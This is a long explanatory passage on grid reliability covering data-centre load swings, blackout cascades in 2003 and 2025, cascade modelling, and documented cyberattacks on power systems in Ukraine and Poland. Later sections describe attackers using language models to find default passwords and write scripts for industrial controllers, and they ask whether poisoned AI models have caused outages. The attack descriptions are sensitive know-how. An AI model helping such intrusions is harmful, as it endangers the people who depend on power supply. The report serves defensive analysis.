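| Workload scheduling | Little help | Staggers jobs so that their swings cancel | Little help | Slows some jobs |
| Energy storage and filters | Can help a facility stay connected | Smooths demand | Absorbs fast changes if the equipment responds quickly enough | Cost |
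| Monitoring | Helps to find the cause | Identifies the jobs responsible | Needs fast sensors | Someone or something still has to act |
| Ride-through requirements | Keep facilities connected during brief faults | Little help | Little help | Some equipment can't tolerate large voltage changes |

Scheduling is the cheapest remedy for slow oscillation. Alexakis and colleagues briefly delay jobs so that one job calculates while another waits, as in the toy example. In the test with 20 computers, scaled up to 1 GW, this cut the oscillation in demand by 84%, from 199 to 31 MW. In a simulation of two large data centres, it reduced voltage swings at 47 substations by 47–76%, but it also reduced the computing work done by about 3%.

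Staggering jobs works best when their timing is regular. It kept its full effect when the timing varied by up to 3%, but at 10% it removed only 40–50% of the oscillation's energy. The data centre's operator also has to protect the scheduling software, because an intruder who controls it can synchronise the jobs.

Storage can smooth a data centre's demand without relying on the jobs to limit their own power swings. Batteries or supercapacitors, which charge and discharge very quickly, can supply the peaks and recharge during the dips. But a data centre's existing batteries may not do this. In the Virginia events, backup systems protected the computers by taking them off the grid, which was bad for everyone else connected to it. Operators can also make GPUs use extra power during the quiet phases, but that wastes a lot of energy.

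Monitoring can identify the jobs behind a slow oscillation by comparing each job's power use with the facility's total. In a simulation with 5,040 groups of computers, Alexakis and colleagues' method ranked all 3,455 groups running the three large jobs above the rest. The method couldn't distinguish malicious customers from inefficient ones, but the operator can slow or stop the jobs in either case. Fast distortion is harder to detect. Ji and colleagues found that routine power readings gave limited warning of it, while dedicated sensors on the electrical equipment did much better.

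Ride-through requirements, which oblige a facility to stay connected during a brief disturbance, are the most direct answer to the Virginia events. The chair of PJM's Operating Committee, Emanuel Bernabeu, said the data centres were "too sensitive" and disconnected too early. Solar and wind inverters once caused a similar problem, and PJM approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019. Ride-through requirements for data centres wouldn't stop a customer from creating an oscillation or an intruder from disconnecting a building.

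### Rules in North America

NERC issued its highest level of alert on 4 May 2026. Its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that NERC had seen sudden load reductions and significant oscillations develop within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

NERC's alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven actions for grid companies. These include collecting realistic models of data centres, studying what happens if many disconnect together, testing new facilities at higher and lower voltages, and installing recorders that capture faults. The companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but NERC can't penalise them for failing to take the actions. None of the seven deals specifically with a malicious customer.

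Patel (2026), in *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for data centres and similar loads. The order came on 16 July, six days before the largest Virginia event. NERC has until 31 December 2026 to submit the first set, but PJM says that set won't include minimum ride-through requirements, which it expects in 2027. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November.

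Texas has moved faster. In *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, Cooper (2026) wrote in November that the first facilities built to the state's new ride-through standard were about to start operating. Cooper, who runs ON.energy, a company that stands to gain from such rules, argues that they haven't slowed development. The next serious fault near those facilities will better show whether the standard works.

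## How one failure spreads across a grid

Grids survive most equipment failures, as PJM's did in July 2026 when 3,800 MW of data-centre demand disappeared. An attack that disables a line, an inverter or a data centre has much the same immediate physical effect as an accidental failure, and it causes a regional blackout only if the disturbance spreads. Large accidents are therefore the best evidence of how a large attack might unfold, and investigators have reconstructed two of them almost second by second.

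### Four lines and the N-1 rule

Suppose four identical lines bring 280 MW to a city. Each carries 70 MW and can safely carry 100 MW.

| Lines in service | Flow on each line | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 70 MW | Normal operation |
| 3 | 93.3 MW | Within the limit |
| 2 | 140 MW | Relays disconnect both lines |
| 0 | None | The city loses all 280 MW |

This grid meets the N-1 rule until one line fails. After that, losing another would put 140 MW on each of the remaining two lines. The operator has to restore the margin by cutting the total flow to 200 MW, for example by starting generators inside the city. If none are available, the operator may have to disconnect 80 MW of customers as a precaution, which is unpopular when everything still seems to work.

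The rule therefore does not protect against two lines failing together, or against a second failure before the operator has responded to the first. It also depends on accurate measurements. If false measurements show 70 MW on each line when the real flow is 80 MW, the control-room software will report that the grid is secure, but losing one line would put 106.7 MW on each of the others.

An overloaded line may stay connected for several minutes while it heats up and sags toward the ground, which gives operators some time to act. Other failures can spread much faster.

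### Frequency, voltage and mistaken relays

Automatically disconnecting customers normally stops a fall in frequency, but generators also have relays that disconnect them at low frequency to prevent damage. If those relays act before the grid has shed enough demand, the power shortage grows and the frequency falls faster. Britain avoided this in August 2019, when a frequency disturbance cut off more than a million customers for nearly an hour, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

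Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of alternating-current equipment without delivering net energy. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power, while lightly loaded ones supply it. When the voltage drops, equipment such as GPU clusters draws more current, so the lines absorb more reactive power, which can lower the voltage further. High voltage can also rise further if it causes generators that were absorbing reactive power to disconnect.

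Protection relays can spread a disturbance by reacting to a fault that doesn't exist. Many lines have relays that divide the voltage by the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the ratio falls sharply and the relay opens the breaker. A very heavy load can also lower the ratio. For example, if the voltage falls to 80% of normal while the current doubles, the ratio falls to 40% of its usual value. The risk is greatest with zone 3, a slower backup setting that covers faults well beyond the end of the line and so reacts to a smaller drop in the ratio.

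Operators can stop many of these sequences early, but only if they know that something has failed, which the operators in Ohio in 2003 did not.

### North America, 14 August 2003

The blackout of August 14, 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern and midwestern United States and Ontario. The grid lost 61,800 MW of demand, and some areas had no electricity for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start to FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio.

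At 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software got stuck while processing an event. New data piled up behind it, and the control room received no more alarms. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that the fault lay in a program with about four million lines of code. The rest of the system continued to collect valid measurements, so the operators could have found the problem by searching their screens, but they had no reason to because nothing warned them that the alarms had stopped.

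At 14:32, a neighbouring utility phoned FirstEnergy about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operators had no record of it. The main server failed at 14:41. Its work, including the stuck alarm program, moved to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Some screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds then took up to 59 seconds. Computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed it, but they didn't ask the control room whether the alarms worked.

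Over the next hour, the region lost four high-voltage lines.

| Time | Cause of the disconnection | Load, as a share of the line's emergency rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15:05 | Contact with a tree | 44% |
| 15:32 | Contact with a tree | 88% |
| 15:41 | Contact with a tree | 93% |
| 16:05:57 | Zone 3 relay, with no fault on the line | Over 100% |

None of the first three lines to fail was overloaded. FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to them, and each time a line failed, more power flowed onto the remaining lines, which heated up and sagged. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* calls these "non-random, common mode failures", meaning they had the same underlying cause. According to the report, three such lines were extremely unlikely to fail independently within half an hour.

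After the third high-voltage line failed, power shifted to lower-voltage lines, many of which also failed. Their loss overloaded the fourth high-voltage line. Its relay measured high current and low voltage, which matched the pattern of a distant short circuit, and opened the breaker as designed.

The regional coordinator, MISO, might have warned FirstEnergy, but its state estimator had stopped producing results because its model of the grid didn't account for lines that had failed elsewhere. In terms of the earlier state-estimation example, MISO had the wrong H, though nobody had tampered with it. The estimator produced a solution again at 15:41, just before the third line disconnected.

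The cascade then sped up, and within about seven minutes of the fourth line's loss, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. Power surged around Lake Erie toward Michigan and northern Ohio, and more relays responded to the surge as if it were a fault. The Northeast separated from the rest of the eastern grid with too little generation to meet its demand, and broke into smaller pieces.

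The Task Force concluded that cutting off a significant number of customers around Cleveland was the only way to relieve the third line before it failed. It also found that automatically disconnecting customers when voltage dropped, which the area had no system to do, might have stopped the cascade by 16:09. Either measure would have looked like a failure at the time but would have affected far fewer people than the cascade did.

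NERC attributes the 2003 blackout to FirstEnergy's lack of awareness, its poor tree-cutting, and inadequate support from the regional coordinators. The Task Force adds that FirstEnergy didn't understand its own network's weaknesses. The Task Force's security investigators found no evidence that an attacker, worm or virus caused or contributed to the blackout, and dismissed al-Qaeda's reported claims of responsibility. They found poor security at some of the companies, including loosely controlled access to computers. An attacker who disabled an alarm program could leave operators similarly unaware, but the 2003 blackout also required three lines to touch trees.

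### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

In the Iberian blackout, the voltage rose too high and the grid collapsed in less than 90 seconds. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 16 hours in parts of Spain. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), presented on 20 March, describes it as the first blackout of its kind in Europe.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the 472-page report, gives this sequence.

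| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:03–12:22 | Power oscillates twice, and operators reduce exports and reconnect lines to damp the swings |
| From 12:32:00 | Voltages rise, while large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer disconnects because of high voltage, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects |
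| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | Relays open the alternating-current lines to France |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the collapse is complete |

The operators' response to the oscillations worked, but it also left lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Many wind and solar plants then made the problem worse because Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Suppose such a plant produces 100 MW and absorbs 10 units of reactive power. If it cuts its output to 50 MW, it absorbs only 5 units, even if the voltage is rising and it should absorb more.

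Several other safeguards were also weak. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the operator required. Shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, could have helped, but only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had switched some off when the oscillations lowered the voltage and didn't have time to switch them back on by hand.

Spain also allowed the voltage on its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts on occasion, compared with 420 in Portugal. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so there was little or no safety margin. Relays disconnected some plants below the required voltage or without the required delay. Data from two inverter makers show that rooftop solar systems also disconnected as the voltage rose.

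Automatic systems disconnected customers as designed when the frequency fell. This is the right response to a shortage of generation, but it couldn't correct the high voltage. Losing demand tends to raise the voltage further, as it did in Virginia. The panel found in simulations that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

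The grid had met the N-1 rule that morning, according to Digital Substation. It lost a little over 2.5 GW of generation before it collapsed, less than continental Europe's 3 GW of fast reserves. Megawatts alone are therefore a poor guide to how many inverters an attacker would need.

Carbon Brief reported that Spain's grid operator provisionally ruled out a cyberattack soon after the blackout. ENTSO-E's (2026) announcement of the final report lists only technical and regulatory causes, including oscillations, weak voltage control and generator disconnections. Investigators couldn't explain why 208 MW of small wind and solar units dropped out or cut their output in the last minute and a half. The missing explanation isn't evidence of sabotage, and the known faults are enough to explain the collapse.

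### Three ways to model a cascade

The simplest models treat a grid as a set of points joined by links. They may count how many points remain connected after a failure, or move an abstract "load" onto other routes. *A model for cascading failures in complex networks* applied the second approach to the internet and the western US grid. These models need little data and can represent very large networks, but electricity spreads over every available path according to the lines' electrical properties, unlike an internet message, which is sent along a particular route.

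A power-flow model calculates how a failure spreads. It removes a failed line, works out the new flows, disconnects any overloaded lines and repeats until nothing more fails. A dynamic simulation also tracks generators, controls and relays over time, often in steps of a few thousandths of a second.

| Type of model | Result after two of the four toy lines fail | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
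| Network-connection | The city remains connected, so there is no blackout | Leaves out electrical flows or simplifies them heavily |
| Power-flow | Each remaining line carries 140 MW and disconnects | Usually leaves out timing, swings and relay errors |
| Dynamic | The same overload, plus the timing and the effect on voltage and frequency | Needs detailed, accurate data about equipment |

In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) simulated random failures and deliberate attacks and compared two connection-based measures of damage with blackout sizes from a model of cascading failures. The broad trends were sometimes similar, but in individual simulations the measures correlated only mildly with blackout size. A utility that identifies critical substations by their connections alone could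 therefore protect the wrong ones.

Power-flow models also miss some failures. A model that disconnects lines only when they exceed their ratings would have missed the first three line failures in Ohio, and one that ignores voltage would have missed the whole Iberian cascade.

Dynamic simulations can represent both if engineers have the right data, but they often don't. NERC found that inaccurate data about generators and demand hampered attempts to simulate the 2003 blackout, and the Task Force warned that some theories about the blackout's fastest stage might never be provable. Unrealistic starting assumptions can also produce dramatic results, as in the Irvine inverter study, which assumed that its small grid had no spare capacity.

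### When two networks depend on each other

In 2010 Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues published an influential model in *Nature* based only on connections. Its two networks might represent power stations and the communication centres that control them. Each point depends on a partner in the other network, and it fails if its partner fails or if it loses its connection to the largest group of working points in its own network. One failure can therefore cause others in the second network, which cause more in the first.

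For networks with random links, two equations give the share of points still working at the end:

single network: P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

two dependent networks: P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

Here p is the share of points that survive the initial failure, k is the average number of links per point, and P is the share that still work after the cascade. The bracketed expression is the chance that at least one of a point's links leads to the main working group. The second equation squares it because a point and its partner must both have such a link.

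Suppose k is 4. If the initial failure removes 38% of points, 37% of the points in two dependent networks survive. If it removes 39%, none survive, although a single network would still have 54% of its points working. A single network declines smoothly as more points are removed and breaks up completely only when 75% are gone.

The 2020 review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* also identifies this abrupt collapse as the main difference between dependent and isolated networks. Networks with a few highly connected hubs normally withstand random failures well, but dependence can undo this advantage, according to *Spatial Networks* (2010), because a hub becomes fragile if it depends on a poorly connected partner.

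The mathematics is sound, but its application to power grids is doubtful. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a companion text with the same title as the *Nature* paper, uses the Italian blackout of September 2003 as its main example. In its account, a failed power station shut down internet servers, whose failure shut down more power stations. The official investigation by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's grid operators, found instead that a line in Switzerland touched a tree, other lines into Italy overloaded, and Italy lost its electricity imports. The Italian grid's frequency then collapsed.

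Real power stations can also keep running when they lose contact with a control centre, because their controllers and relays act locally. Important communication equipment has backup batteries. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) repeats the claim that dependence between networks caused the Italian blackout, but its own model, applied to Italy's real network, showed that the network was robust to total failure, although parts of it were very vulnerable.

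Grids depend on communications, particularly when restarting. After the Iberian blackout, voice systems failed at power stations and local network companies, which slowed the restoration. An attack on communications during restoration could prolong a blackout even if it had no part in starting it.

### Links that spread trouble and share reserves

Connections between regions let each one borrow power and inertia from the others, but they also carry disturbances. In 2003 the surge around Lake Erie reached New York and Ontario through such links, and the areas to the south and west were mostly unaffected once the links disconnected. Inside the separated area, most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces balanced supply and demand and kept their power. Direct-current links from Québec continued to supply New York and New England.

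On 24 July 2021, the Iberian Peninsula's grid separated from the rest of Europe's for about an hour. Some customers lost power, but the grid suffered no major damage, according to the *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022) by ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators. The peninsula separated again in 2025, but Spain had already lost control of its voltage, and the separation couldn't prevent a blackout there. It did help contain the blackout, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance.

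Several Spanish regions tried to restart on their own and failed. France and Morocco then supplied power to help restart the Spanish grid. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, says the connection to the rest of Europe was crucial to the recovery and argues for more such links. It builds and runs them, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the order of events supports it.

Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht found in 2012 that adding a few links between two model networks reduced the largest cascades, because each network could absorb some of the other's excess load. Adding too many links made large cascades more likely again. *Multilayer Network Science* (2024) also compares how a cascade that starts in one network spreads with different numbers of links. These models use abstract loads that move from point to point, so they support a moderate number of links in principle but can't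 be used to decide whether Spain needs another line to France.

Direct-current links offer a compromise because their electronics control how much power flows, so two grids can share reserves without being synchronized. But how a link responds to a disturbance depends on its settings. In 2025, the direct-current link between Spain and France kept transferring a constant amount of power until seconds before the blackout.

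### Why very large blackouts aren't freak events

Each outage puts stress on the rest of the grid and makes another outage more likely. If failures were independent, very large blackouts would be almost impossible. If each failure causes an average of 0.5 further failures, one initial failure leads to an average total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 failures, including the first. If each causes 0.9, the average total is 10, and if each causes 0.99, it is 100. A hot afternoon with several lines out for maintenance may move a grid from the first case toward the last.

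The result is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which large events are rare but much more common than a bell curve or similar distribution would predict. A toy comparison illustrates the difference, with both columns starting from the same number of small blackouts.

| Size of blackout | Number per decade, heavy tail | Number per decade, thin tail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 100 MW | 100 | 100 |
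| At least 1,000 MW | 10 | 10 |
| At least 10,000 MW | 1 | 0.000000001 |

In the heavy-tailed column, a blackout ten times as large is ten times as rare. In the thin-tailed column, every additional 900 MW makes a blackout ten times as rare. At that rate, a 10,000 MW blackout would happen about once in 10 billion years. Someone who had seen only the smaller blackouts couldn't tell which column described the grid.

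In a 2004 study, Carreras and colleagues found a heavy tail in 15 years of North American blackout records. They suggested that grids drift toward the limit of the load they can carry. Growing demand and pressure to cut costs use up spare capacity, and utilities add more after a serious blackout. *Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (2022) lists several studies of this idea, which researchers call self-organised criticality. The heavy tail is better established than the explanation, because several other processes can produce one.

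This makes the outcome of an attack hard for the attacker to predict. The same attack might cause a brief dip in frequency in April and a regional blackout in August. For the same reason, an average over many simulations, including the simulated data-centre attacks, can hide the few runs that account for most of the harm.

### Identical devices that are far apart

An ordinary cascade travels through power lines and usually weakens with distance, which the Task Force compares to ripples from a stone thrown into a pond. Dense, higher-voltage parts of the network also helped absorb the power swings during the 2003 blackout. A shared software flaw doesn't depend on power lines to spread, so it can disable equipment in Lisbon and Warsaw at the same time.

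Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Suppose each of the four toy lines has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, independently of the others. The chance that at least two fail in the same hour is about 6 in a million. Now suppose all four use the same model of relay, and a bad update has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening several lines in that hour. That is 100 in a million, about 17 times the risk from independent failures. Better maintenance of each line would barely reduce this shared risk.

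A shared policy or rule can also make equipment fail together. In Ohio the three lines shared a tree-cutting policy, and in Spain many wind and solar plants shared a rule about reactive power. Both cases were accidental, and the equipment in each was in one region. A manufacturer's update service or a hidden function in a widely used chip could cause similar failures over a much larger area.

In *Surfing the Wave*, a study for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Stockton (2025) warns that a widely shared vulnerability could stop distributed energy resources in several US regions at once. Stockton also argues that spreading generation over many small sites can make a grid more resilient, because an enemy must hit more targets. This second point holds only if the sites don't all depend on the same server.

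Regions that use the same AI model can all make the same error at once. Suppose ten regions forecast demand independently, each with a typical error of 300 MW. Some forecasts will be too high and others too low, so the typical error in the total is about 300 × √10 ≈ 950 MW. If all ten use the same model and it makes the same 300 MW error everywhere, the total error is 3,000 MW. If the forecasts are too low, every region schedules too little generation and none has spare power to lend, so the regions also lose much of the benefit of being connected. There is no public record of a shared forecasting model causing this on a real grid.

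Using different suppliers reduces the risk, but less so if their products use the same chip, open-source code or weather data. The N-1 rule could cover such failures if planners counted the failure of a shared component as a single failure. They would then simulate losing every inverter that depends on a particular update server, as they now simulate losing one large power station.

### What a blackout might cost

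The best-known estimate of the cost of a cyberattack on a power grid comes from *Business Blackout*, which Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published in 2015 with the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies. In the scenario, attackers damage 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leave 93 million people without power. Estimates range from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion, depending on the version of the scenario. The table breaks down the $544 billion total for the middle version.

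| Stage | What happens in the scenario | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break-in | Malware reaches the generators' control systems | Assumption |
| Damage | Generators producing 18,000 MW stop working | Assumption |
| Cascade | The regional grid fails completely | Expert judgement |
| Restoration | Half the power returns within 3 days and 90% within 21 | Assumption |
| Direct losses | $130 billion | Economic model |
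| Total losses over five years | $544 billion | Economic model |

Lloyd's had specialists review whether the attack was plausible, but it didn't estimate the chance of success from past attacks, which were too few for that. The $544 billion is therefore an estimate of what such a blackout would cost if it happened, not a forecast.

The 2003 blackout provides a partial check on the Lloyd's scenario. It affected about 50 million people and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion, according to estimates the Task Force cites. The Lloyd's scenario affects nearly twice as many people, but its direct losses are 13 to 33 times as large. Inflation between 2003 and 2015 explains only a small part of the gap, so most of it must come from differences in how long the outages last and what the two estimates include.

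The restoration time is thus one of the most important assumptions, and one of the most doubtful. Utilities can't quickly replace 50 large generators, but the scenario leaves most generators undamaged. Spain restored its whole transmission network in about 16 hours after a complete collapse. A restart would take longer if operators feared that malware was still in their control systems, and long outages are possible if attackers destroy equipment that takes months to replace. Even with these risks, three weeks is a severe case.

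To turn a scenario into a risk, an insurer would need several more numbers:

expected yearly cost = attempts per year × chance of success × chance that the grid collapses × cost of the blackout

If attackers make one attempt every 20 years with a 1% chance of success, and a successful attack has a 50% chance of causing a collapse that costs $544 billion, the expected loss is $136 million a year. With a 10% chance of success, it is $1.36 billion a year. These inputs are invented, and no public record of attacks is long enough to show which chance of success is closer to the truth. A more detailed economic model would refine the cost estimate but not the other inputs.

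## What attackers have done to power systems, and what AI adds to their means

Real attacks on power systems are too rare to give the insurer the numbers it lacks, but investigators have described several in detail. The best-documented blackouts caused by hackers happened in Ukraine. A wider attack in Poland in December 2025 left no customers without power. In each case the attackers relied on ordinary access, such as stolen or default passwords. Some attackers now use AI to prepare, but laboratory tests have produced far more dramatic results than investigators have found in real intrusions.

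### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations belonging to three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They had broken in months earlier through infected email attachments, then stolen staff passwords and studied the control systems. On the day, they operated the breakers through the companies' control software while some operators watched the cursor move on their screens. They also disabled devices that carried commands to the substations, erased data and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers couldn't get through.

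About 225,000 customers lost power for one to six hours. Engineers restored it by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. Parts of the network ran without full remote control for months. Ukraine's energy ministry estimated that up to 73 MWh of electricity went undelivered, about 0.015% of the country's daily consumption.

The second attack came on 17 December 2016, at one transmission substation near Kyiv. The city lost about 200 MW, a fifth of its demand at that time of night, for a little over an hour. This time the hackers used malware, known as Industroyer or CrashOverride, that sent commands to the breakers automatically. Staff again restored power by hand. The security company Dragos concluded in 2019 that the hackers had also tried to disable protection relays, which could have let equipment burn out when staff switched the power back on. The attempt failed, apparently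 because of mistakes in the code.

In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over both attacks. Security researchers call the group Sandworm. According to the security company Mandiant, Sandworm also opened breakers at a Ukrainian substation in October 2022, during a wave of missile strikes, and caused an outage of undisclosed size.

### Poland, December 2025

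On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants, and a manufacturing company. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cybersecurity teams, compares the attacks to arson because the attackers wanted only to destroy and never asked for a ransom.

At the wind and solar farms, the attackers got in through internet-facing devices that served as both firewall and remote-access gateway. Logging in required only a password, and companies in the industry often reuse passwords across several sites. Many controllers inside still had their factory passwords. The attackers loaded corrupted firmware onto some and deleted the files on others. Some of these controllers could check the signature on new firmware, but nobody had turned this check on.

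The distribution companies lost contact with the sites and could no longer control them remotely. The sites kept generating, and CERT Polska says losing all 30 would not have destabilised the Polish grid. The attackers also disabled protection relays in two cases. A disabled relay can't clear a fault, so this might have mattered more if a short circuit had followed.

The larger heat and power plant supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Suspicious activity began there between March and May 2025, and intruders later stole passwords and examined the industrial control systems. On 29 December they released a program designed to erase data. Security software stopped it on more than 100 computers where it had already started, and a second attempt that day also failed.

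Investigators took more than three months to reconstruct the attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 residents. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers moved from a wind farm into a private mobile network that a distribution company used to reach its equipment, and from there to a controller at the plant that still had its default password. The mobile network allowed any connected device to contact any other. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that took this route, and says that many other countries use similar configurations.

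The intruders studied the plant for about a week. At around 7 am on the 29th, they stopped the controllers of a steam turbine and a water treatment system and locked staff out with new passwords. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, starting at about 7:30, while the intruders were still in the network. Customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

| Attack | Way in | Equipment affected | Supply lost to customers | Recovery |
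| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Infected emails, then stolen passwords | Breakers at about 30 substations | 225,000 customers, 1–6 hours | By hand |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Earlier break-in to the operator's network | One transmission substation | About 200 MW, just over an hour | By hand |
| Polish wind and solar farms | Remote-access gateways | Controllers, communication devices, some relays | None | Generation continued without remote control |
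| Larger Polish plant | Remote-access gateway | Office computers and servers | None | Security software stopped the main attack |
| Smaller Polish plant | A wind farm, then a private mobile network | Turbine and water treatment controllers | None | Staff reloaded backups after a short outage at the plant |

Investigators disagree about who attacked Poland. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and routers largely matched those of the group Static Tundra. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this group has links to a unit of the FSB, Russia's security service, and that the security companies ESET and Dragos had blamed a different group, Sandworm, with moderate confidence. CERT Polska saw some resemblance to Sandworm's earlier malware but considered it too slight to settle the matter. If CERT Polska is right, a group previously known for spying on energy companies has turned to sabotage.

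### Reports from 2026

In January 2026, much of Caracas lost power during the US operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump attributed the outage to "a certain expertise that we have", and unnamed US officials later told *The New York Times* that a cyberattack had caused it. No incident-response team has published a technical account, so the equipment affected and the attackers' route to it remain unknown.

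In August, the *Telegraph* reported that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant and prompted a four-day shutdown. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) repeats the newspaper's statement that the wider power supply was unaffected, and adds that the type of plant and the devices involved are unknown. The report remains an allegation about one plant until an operator or government confirms it.

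The clearest physical damage of the year came on 11 and 12 October, when someone changed the defrost settings of refrigeration controllers at more than 700 supermarkets in France, causing fires and losses estimated in the tens of millions of euros. France blamed a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026). This was not an attack on the grid, and if each shop's refrigeration drew 50 kW, all 700 would total 35 MW, far too little to disturb the French grid. But it shows that someone can misuse similar devices at hundreds of sites within two days, a threat that had been largely theoretical for inverters.

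### Has a backdoored chip or a poisoned model ever caused an outage?

No publicly documented grid outage is known to have come from a backdoored chip or a malicious algorithm. Investigators attribute the damage in Ukraine and Poland to attackers' use of passwords, remote access and malware. The corrupted firmware in Poland comes closest to a tampered device, but the attackers loaded it over the network onto equipment that had arrived intact. It also disabled the controllers immediately instead of waiting for a trigger.

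Public reporting could miss such a case. *Cybersecurity and Resilience of Smart Grids* (Jørgensen and Ma, 2026) observes that recent incidents have tended to involve long-term access, ransomware or attacks that defenders caught in time, with fewer large, visible outages. Utilities and governments may keep such incidents secret. Evidence can also be lost, as it was at the smaller Polish plant, where the attackers wrecked the controller they had come in through and staff erased the other controllers' logs by resetting them. The company first blamed a contractor's engineers, and CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew of other attacks that day.

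A trojan that makes one inverter fail could easily be mistaken for a faulty part, since even a password attack can be mistaken for a contractor's error. An attack that blacked out a region would be harder to miss, because investigators would spend months examining the blackout, as they did after the one in Iberia. The public record is therefore good evidence that no attack on a chip or AI model has caused a major blackout, but weak evidence about whether such attacks have caused small, unexplained failures.

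Attackers may also have had little reason to try more expensive methods, since passwords were enough to reach 30 Polish sites. Better password security could make those methods more attractive.

### What attackers have used AI for

To disrupt industrial equipment, an attacker has to find a weakness, learn how unfamiliar devices work, write code for them and plan the order of the steps. AI can help with all four. The devices are often programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small computers that run pumps, turbines and other machinery. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers used to need the device itself or a lot of time to study its manuals. A language model can summarise a manual in minutes.

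In 2024 OpenAI banned accounts that it linked to CyberAv3ngers, an Iranian group that had used ChatGPT to look up default passwords for controllers and to draft scripts. IntelFusions reports that in October 2026 the security company Recorded Future found that servers the group probably uses held software for connecting to several AI models. Recorded Future didn't confirm what the group had done with the models, and it hasn't independently tied the group to the French attack.

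In August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) issued the advisory *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. It describes attackers who look for Siemens controllers exposed to the internet and target them with AI-generated scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts can read and change data in the controllers. Energy is among the most targeted sectors, along with water, chemicals and manufacturing.

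The agencies observed attackers reading and writing data on the controllers. They judge that the attackers are probably exploring targets and testing tools to prepare for later disruption. The advisory names no culprit and reports no power cut. It says AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time" needed to write such tools, but gives no measurement and doesn't explain how the agencies recognised the scripts as AI-generated. The scripts exploit known flaws and weak passwords, so the first remedies are familiar, such as taking controllers off the internet and installing updates.

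Between December 2025 and February 2026, an intruder compromised several Mexican government organisations, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI for core parts of the work. Dragos studied the recovered material and found that the intruder had used AI to identify and target industrial systems, according to Process Online's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* (2026).

AI also had a small part in the Polish attack. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote most of the data-erasing script that the attackers used at the manufacturing company. The script overwrote only about two-thirds of each file, apparently to save time, but so inefficiently that overwriting the whole file would have been faster. The attackers used a different program at the energy sites, which CERT Polska doesn't attribute to AI.

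Newer tools carry out break-ins largely on their own. IntelFusions describes one called ARTEX, which issued about 7,000 commands from a single exposed server. Recorded Future counted 2,978 servers running it on 19 November 2026, twice as many as a month earlier. This is a count of servers rather than confirmed attacks, and nothing connects the servers to a power outage.

### Tests on simulated and laboratory systems

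Governments, laboratories and security companies have tested how far AI can get in an industrial attack. They measured different things, so their success rates aren't directly comparable.

| Test | Setting | Task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
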